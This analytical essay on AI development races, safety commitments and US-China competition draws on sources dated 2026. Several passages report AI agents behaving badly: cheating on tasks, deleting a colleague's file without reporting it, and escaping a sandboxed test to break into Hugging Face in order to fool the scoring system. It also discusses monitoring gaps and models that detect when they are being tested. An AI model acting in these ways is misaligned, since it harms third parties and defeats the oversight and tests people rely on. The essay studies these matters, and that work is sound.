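Developers can less easily improve their ranking with a well-written policy when the ranking is based on tests of their models. On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 safety tests. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Faisal reports that this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was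 still using, and didn't report it.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will inspire a race to the top, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version (2026) of a TechCrunch report. It is too early to tell whether it will, because developers released all of these models before the ranking existed. But companies in the same race can have very different rates of cheating. The two with the lowest rates also sell some of the most capable models, so honest agents don't seem to put a company at a commercial disadvantage.

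Cheating may have been falling before anyone published a ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, although the estimates are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%). Anthropic could have been responding to customers, or its training methods may have improved. A further fall in 2027 therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the tracker worked. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did an earlier study of cheating, but it can't serve as a baseline because it used a different test.

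Comparing companies' results could encourage each company to work on its weakest one, but companies can also choose to advertise their best. Google, for example, did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

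The tracker's independence is open to question. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, a role the OpenAI Foundation confirmed in September, and OpenAI came first on cheating. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Google's lead on prompt injection is evidence against simple favouritism towards OpenAI. Gray Swan keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the tests hard for outsiders to repeat.

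### Should careful people take part?

Amodei concedes a serious drawback to the race to the top. It works better for a company in the lead, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this trade-off is a bad one, because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its care, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He would prefer Anthropic to set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts would still work, though less powerfully.

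In Gan's model, adding a third developer raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To cancel this out, a careful newcomer's example would have to cut the industry's total hazard by nearly half. The spread of frameworks is not evidence of an effect that large, although published safety methods could add to it. This is a rough estimate, because Gan's figures depend on an assumed starting risk, and a new company adds less danger if its staff and chips would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

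The argument also helps Anthropic recruit people who might otherwise avoid the industry. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the argument false. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and its decision to keep Claude private in 2022 supports this claim. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed. Anthropic's share prospectus acknowledges existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, but companies list dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

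Some people who worked on safety at Anthropic doubt that its example is enough. Joe Benton left its safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. He thinks luck is part of why Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

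On October 8, Bengio (2026) urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* argues that safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio also rejects each company's claim that it must win because only it would use the technology responsibly. He thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely.

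Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the matter, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter says it needs people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

The case for leaving an AI company depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable slows the company down a little by resigning, even if the company eventually finds a replacement. When someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour resigns, the company may simply become worse at finding problems. Much of what the public knows about shortened tests also came from people inside the companies.

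Researchers who leave frontier developers also affect the race to the top. A company has a reason to improve if doing so could attract candidates who care about safety, but not if those candidates will never work for any frontier developer. Researchers who leave would therefore put more pressure on companies by saying what changes would bring them back than by ruling out a return.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

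Both sides can explain why companies copy a cheap practice that customers like. They disagree about whether companies will also copy costly precautions against disasters that customers don't pay to prevent. If Amodei is right, we should see rivals adopt some of these precautions before any law requires them to. Anthropic's first steps towards limiting its own pace are a good test, because matching them would slow a competitor down.

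Another test is whether other companies keep their safety commitments when the leader weakens its own. Eight companies had conditions for halting development in December 2025, and Anthropic dropped its original pledge to pause two months later. If the other seven keep their conditions, the practice no longer depends on Anthropic's example. If they drop them and cite Anthropic, its example can weaken other companies' commitments as well as strengthen them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, so researchers could check whether other companies tend to change their policies after Anthropic does.

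Gray Swan could test whether public rankings make developers more careful. It is developing 12 more tests with Nvidia, and could publish the results of six, chosen at random, while keeping the other six private for a year. If developers improved more on the tests with published results, public comparison would be the likely reason.

AI companies hold the best evidence on recruitment. Many employers ask candidates why they turned down an offer. If AI companies let an outside researcher compare those answers with later policy changes, the researcher could check whether Amodei's "almost without fail" is accurate.

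## Which dangers grow when developers take less care?

Developers who hurry can cause harm in at least four ways: they can release a model with an untested ability that people misuse, leave an unintended goal in a model, let someone steal the model, or stop having people check what it does. The safety work that prevents these harms takes anywhere from minutes to years.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step on a path to disaster doesn't support the whole sequence. A mistake becomes a permanent catastrophe only if it spreads, gets past everyone who could stop it, and does damage that society can't repair.

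### Misuse of untested abilities

Developers don't choose every ability their models gain. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer needs to know before release, so it can train the model to refuse and block dangerous requests. Finding out can take weeks, as with OpenAI's Astra, or months, as with GPT-4.

Safety tests can lead developers to add safeguards even when the results are inconclusive. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support, noted in its February 2026 edition that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer that skipped such tests would lack this reason to add safeguards.

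Haste matters most when a developer cannot undo a release, as with an open-weight model.

### Unintended goals

A model that cheats successfully in training learns to cheat more. To prevent this, developers look for cheating during training, repair the tasks that reward it and retrain the model. They can't say in advance how long this will take, because no test can show that a model has no unintended goals left.

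A pause of several weeks may be enough to deal with misbehaviour a company has already seen, but finding out why models misbehave and catching problems nobody has noticed probably takes much longer. Five weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff improved safeguards and gathered evidence of alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

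### Stolen models

Someone who steals a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, undoing much of the developer's safety work. Theft can also make a race more dangerous by shrinking the front-runner's lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 90% if losing is as bad as a disaster.

Companies can limit who has access to a model's parameters and isolate the computers that hold them. Some of these measures take weeks. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security and concludes that the highest, which protects against the most capable governments, would need years of further work. A company that wants this level of protection therefore has to start work years before it has a model worth stealing.

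Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's security has lagged behind its growth. Independent researchers found flaws that exposed staff messages, source code and users' chats, and OpenAI did not take their reports seriously at first, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation. OpenAI replied that it acts immediately on such reports. The flaws are not evidence that anyone took a model.

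### Human checks

Testing delays a product once, but human checking takes time whenever the product is in use. If an AI agent takes 100 actions an hour and a person needs one minute to check each, every hour of the agent's work requires 100 minutes of checking. A company that drops the checks avoids the delay and saves the checkers' wages, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same.

Developers can reduce the human work of monitoring AI systems by having software check every action and alert a person only when something looks wrong. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such monitoring works only if the software detects the problem and someone has the authority to stop the work.

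Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may still be able to replace an AI system or take back the decisions they handed to it, so handing over decisions is not in itself a loss of control. The danger grows if companies also lose the staff and skills they would need to do either.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible.

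Agents that were stuck found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Starting on July 11, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no one had directed them to do this. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity.

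OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents could already produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

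The agents' effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to evade. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, while others refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their behaviour looks much more like extreme cheating on a test than a plan to escape human control.

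The agents obtained limited private data and login credentials from Hugging Face, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research system. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack the most severe of its kind that the company has found.

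Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called an incident involving OpenAI's agents the first real case of loss of control. Booth also reports that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI could still stop the agents once it noticed them, so this was not a full loss of control.

OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's first alarm came on July 19, and on July 20 it discovered that its own agents were responsible.

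Two of the four paths were involved. Training had strengthened a tendency to cheat, and nobody was watching closely enough. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not use it on this test. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Running the existing software would have taken computing power and some engineering, but not months of research.

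OpenAI had also left off several protections that it uses in its products. This was partly deliberate, because OpenAI wanted to learn what the models could do without them, but it made monitoring more important. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls made models over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them.

### Did haste play a part?

The strongest evidence that it did comes from internal emails. Months before the attack, two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging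 Face incident* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

In its account of the incident, OpenAI blames the models' training, gaps in monitoring and poor communication, and does not mention haste. One team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage that the agents caused in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI fixed the immediate problem and had resumed the tests by July 8, four days after the outage began. A longer pause might have given someone time to connect the outage with what the team saw in May.

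METR's investigation cannot settle this question. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or response. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". The amount of work can therefore make human checking difficult even without competition.

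Haste probably contributed to the attack, since the two employees asked for better monitoring, which would probably have caught the agents. The link to competition is weaker, because the executives cited a release date and the published passages do not mention a rival. The model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, and the employees may have written before OpenAI trained it.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their models left a test and attacked other systems. Competition could explain why this happened at four companies, but all four were also testing a new kind of agent with tools designed for weaker ones, which could explain it too. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, blames competition. According to 杨, he thinks OpenAI's security is what one would expect from a fast-growing laboratory that cares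 more about beating its rivals than strengthening its systems.

### What a more capable group of agents could do

Amodei writes that a group of agents with the same misalignment but greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet by controlling a lasting network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

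This is a forecast by an expert with an interest in the outcome. Amodei runs OpenAI's closest competitor, and the forecast supports his proposal for slower development. But that proposal would also restrict his own company, and he says Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents.

He gives no calculation for the forecast, which assumes that abilities will grow quickly while alignment stays as poor as it was in July. Agents would also have to keep control of computers whose owners were trying to remove them. Better monitoring could stop an attack early even if the models were no better aligned. The forecast is most useful as a warning about what could happen if developers made their models more capable without improving anything else.

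### How experts rank the dangers

Damage on the scale Amodei describes would count as catastrophic in the largest recent survey of experts on AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

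Participants rated only the risks they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Participants rated each risk twice, once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

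Competitive racing came second in the published severity ranking, but its average score matched those of the first- and third-ranked risks to two decimal places. It ranked lower on the chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive racing | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
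| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated that practical efforts would cut the chance of a catastrophe from racing by more than half, a larger proportional fall than for dangerous capabilities, weapons or concentration of power. The experts may think racing is easier to control. But the researchers did not specify the efforts, so some participants may have imagined binding rules and others only voluntary ones.

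Saeri and colleagues report that individual experts differed sharply on the chance of the worst outcomes. The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from racing has a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%, which measures uncertainty about the average, not the spread of opinion. When each expert chose three top concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, and racing was not among the top five.

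The experts agreed much more about who was responsible. For most risks, they thought the developers of general-purpose AI and the governments and regulators overseeing them should do the most. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60% of participants gave the same score and at least 90% were within one point of it.

The percentages are opinions and are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Racing causes harm largely by making other dangers worse, so adding its 16.6% to their figures would count some disasters twice. The 16.6% also isn't comparable with the 75% in Gan's model, which is an assumed figure for a full-speed takeoff.

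The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that fast development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risks and leaves governments less time to build expertise, though it gives no probability for racing. The report adds that some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes their behavior after release harder to predict. Extra weeks of testing are less useful if a model behaves well only during the test.

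### The case for relying on institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that wants to use a new model, for example, has to connect it to patient records, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and doubling the model's capability would not halve the time all this takes.

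They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. One reason for doubt is what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, a developer's rush to build a better model matters less than how organisations use it, and society has more time to correct mistakes.

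In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to racing. They argue that companies in many industries have cut corners to compete, and that ordinary regulation has often stopped them. Boiler explosions on American steamboats, for instance, became less deadly after Congress tightened inspections in 1852. A careless company can also lose its place in the race. The driverless-car company Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later stopped funding its robotaxis.

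Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it, for example by repairing software flaws quickly and keeping backups that an attacker can't reach. Its big advantage over relying on developers is that it also protects against careless companies, criminals and stolen models.

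Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a serious cyberattack. The chance of at least one attack is 41%. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, that chance falls to 34%. If the developers change nothing but better defences stop half of all attacks, it falls to 23%.

The Hugging Face incident supports part of this view. The victim discovered the break-in and announced it before OpenAI's alarm went off, and the damage was limited. But the agents caused it during a test, before any customer had adopted the main model. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect them from a system that attacks from a developer's laboratory, or from criminals who adopt new tools faster than their victims do.

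Hacking, whose results are easy to check, is also an area where AI is advancing quickly. Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws, but they still have to fix them on every computer that matters. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect, many will take years to strengthen their defences. Slower AI development would give them more time to do so.

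## Are the United States and China racing, and would winning make anyone safer?

American officials often object that slowing AI development would give China the lead. Whether they are right depends on what China is trying to do and what the United States would do with a longer lead.

### What the two governments say they want

The introduction to the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, *Winning the Race*, says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The strategy promises fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI. It sets no target date for AGI, and it also supports government testing of advanced models and research on controlling AI systems.

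In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump compared a new programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project in November 2025, but the Genesis Mission's purpose is to apply AI to scientific research. Private companies still pay for most of the work on generalist systems.

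The word "superintelligence" in recent American documents can be misleading. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

China's official plans concentrate on using AI widely. A 2017 plan sets the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's leaders did call for attention to AGI in April 2023, although the Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI". Chinese companies are more explicit about AGI. DeepSeek describes it as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence.

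In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see none of the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story that China is racing comes almost entirely from people and companies linked to the United States.

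Public plans are weak evidence of secret intentions, and a country that only wants to use AI widely needs many of the same chips as one that wants superintelligence. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. That is about $106 billion a year, compared with the nearly $190 billion a year that OpenAI alone has committed to spending. The programme is very large, but it doesn't look like an attempt to outspend the United States.

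The American government believes it is in a race, and leading companies in both countries want to build AGI. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is racing towards AGI.

### The gap in chips and models

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In December 2025, however, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that even the American government does not always act as if it were racing.

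In November 2026 the US government closed a large gap in its chip export controls. Until then, the controls covered sales of chips but not access to them over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent American chips in another country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change on November 15 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Exports of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also need licences, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States.

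Rented chips matter because China has far less computing power at home. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite photographs, estimated from these how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 Huawei chips, which together match 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

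That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though given the uncertainty in Cottier and Bye's estimate, the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. They found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The largest sites provide only part of the computing power each country can use. Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about a million H100s through foreign data centres in 2026, roughly 12 times Horinger's capacity. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, gives this figure and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came before the November rule, which could take away much of that capacity, and Huawei could not easily replace it. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye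 expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". Parekh, a blogger, estimated in late November that the lead was growing from between three and six months to nine months. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have kept up through talent, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. The November rule will help test this explanation. If Chinese models stay only a few months behind without the rented chips, computing power matters less than Anthropic believes.

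### A race that began with a wrong estimate

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead. The following August, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

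The missile gap was in the United States' favor. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number may have been as low as four. Kennedy had already asked Congress for more missiles that spring. The build-up continued after the correction, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union passed that number around 1970. The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had helped start the race, though Soviet leaders had other reasons to build more missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

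Something similar could happen with AI. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to China. Many of them have a commercial interest in the argument. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it concludes that the United States is determined to win.

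Governments can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. Analysts can now use satellite images to count a data centre's cooling units, as they once counted missiles, but the images can't show what the data centre is training or what a government intends to do with it.

### A channel for emergencies

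After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline to prevent misunderstandings. In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the leaders ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement. The channel is based on separate statements from the two governments, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

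Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. His department helped write the new chip rule, which took effect during that meeting. The United States is therefore trying to cooperate with China on safety while cutting off its supply of computing power.

The channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel also doesn't commit either country to slow down, and it can't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into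 Hugging Face.

### The argument for a long lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for keeping the United States and its allies well ahead in AI. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and armies by 2028 and thinks the countries that build the best systems will set the rules for using them. It worries most about the Chinese Communist Party. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work.

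A lead could also matter in war. Anthropic expects armies to start using new AI abilities within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because the model was skilled at hacking. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to attack American infrastructure through software flaws that no one had yet fixed.

In the paper, Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies less careful and governments less willing to regulate them, and that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

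Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and acted against distillation. It argues that a lead of that size would give democracies time to set rules and a stronger position in safety talks with China. The November rule adopted one of these proposals, which others had also requested. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

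There is a strong case that an American lead would help defend against hacking, because this benefit doesn't require anyone to slow down. If American companies learn what the next models can do a year before China has them, they have a year to repair software. The case that a lead makes AI development safer is weaker, because the leader has to spend the extra time on safety. In the 2028 scenario that Anthropic considers favourable, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and "the lead is growing". If the United States were using up its lead on safety work, it would expect the lead to shrink.

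A lead over China also does little to ease competition among American companies, and how much room a careful company has to work on safety depends on how close its nearest rival is, whichever country that rival is in. A long national lead could still make it easier for the government to impose common rules, since opponents could no longer argue that China was about to overtake the United States. But in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

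### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the usual assumptions behind racing to superintelligence but argue that they give stronger reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

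If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project near completion as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity and so many chips and people.
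- China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave the United States any time for safety.

Spying creates a further problem. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. It could gain that advantage only by improving too fast for rivals to catch up, which would also leave its developers little time to learn how to control it.

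Even a country that kept control of its AI system might lose its democracy. The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their own courts and legislature as well as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman argue that a secret, hurried project would make this worse, because the public would have no say in it.

They conclude that the two countries face what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, restraint by both is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q should hold back too if

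10q > 2q + (1 − q),

which means q only has to be greater than one in nine. This low figure depends on racing alone being worth very little. If it were worth 9, q would have to be greater than one half. If it were worth more than 10, each country would gain by racing whatever the other did.

The argument is strongest against a secret crash programme to build superintelligence. It is weaker against Anthropic's proposal, since a country could be a year ahead in AI without being able to disarm a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. That distinction would be hard to maintain if AI began to improve itself very quickly, because a general lead could then become decisive before a rival could respond.

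Rendall and colleagues also warn about war and loss of control, and add the simplest risk, that the United States might lose the race. But they think a deliberate attack on a rival's AI project is less likely than Katzke and Futerman do, because political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extremely dangerous. They worry more about miscalculation. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side might believe it would win a war. A race could also encourage countries to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, and raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

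They recommend that the United States share what it learns about alignment, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing may be harder with AI, since a method that makes a model follow its developer's intentions can also make it a better product or a better weapon.

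### The threat of sabotage

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to prevent a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to giving one country dominance. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly damage a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb them. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

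They think such deterrence already exists to some extent and want to make it more stable. For example, governments could say in advance what they would do at each stage, and companies could build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also favour export controls and more American chip factories, so they are not asking the United States to stop competing.

Nuclear deterrence has a large advantage over this plan. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. A country that wants to stop a superintelligence project has to act before the project succeeds, and it may not know how close that is. It could act too late, or start a war over an ordinary product. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks could stop a determined project, because a developer could keep copies of its model in several places and restart after an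 attack.

The plan also conflicts with the idea of a safe American lead. The threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage works, and if it works, China might use it to stop a growing American lead from becoming decisive.

### When stopping is in a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated when a purely self-interested country would support a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means putting safety first, and one country still gets superintelligence eventually.

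A country scores 1 if it wins safely, and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the advantage of winning. If the winner paused, its system is certain to be safe. If it raced, there is a 15% chance of a disaster, which costs both countries C. A country whose rival pauses does better by pausing too if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1.

A country whose rival races should pause anyway if

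C ≥ sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

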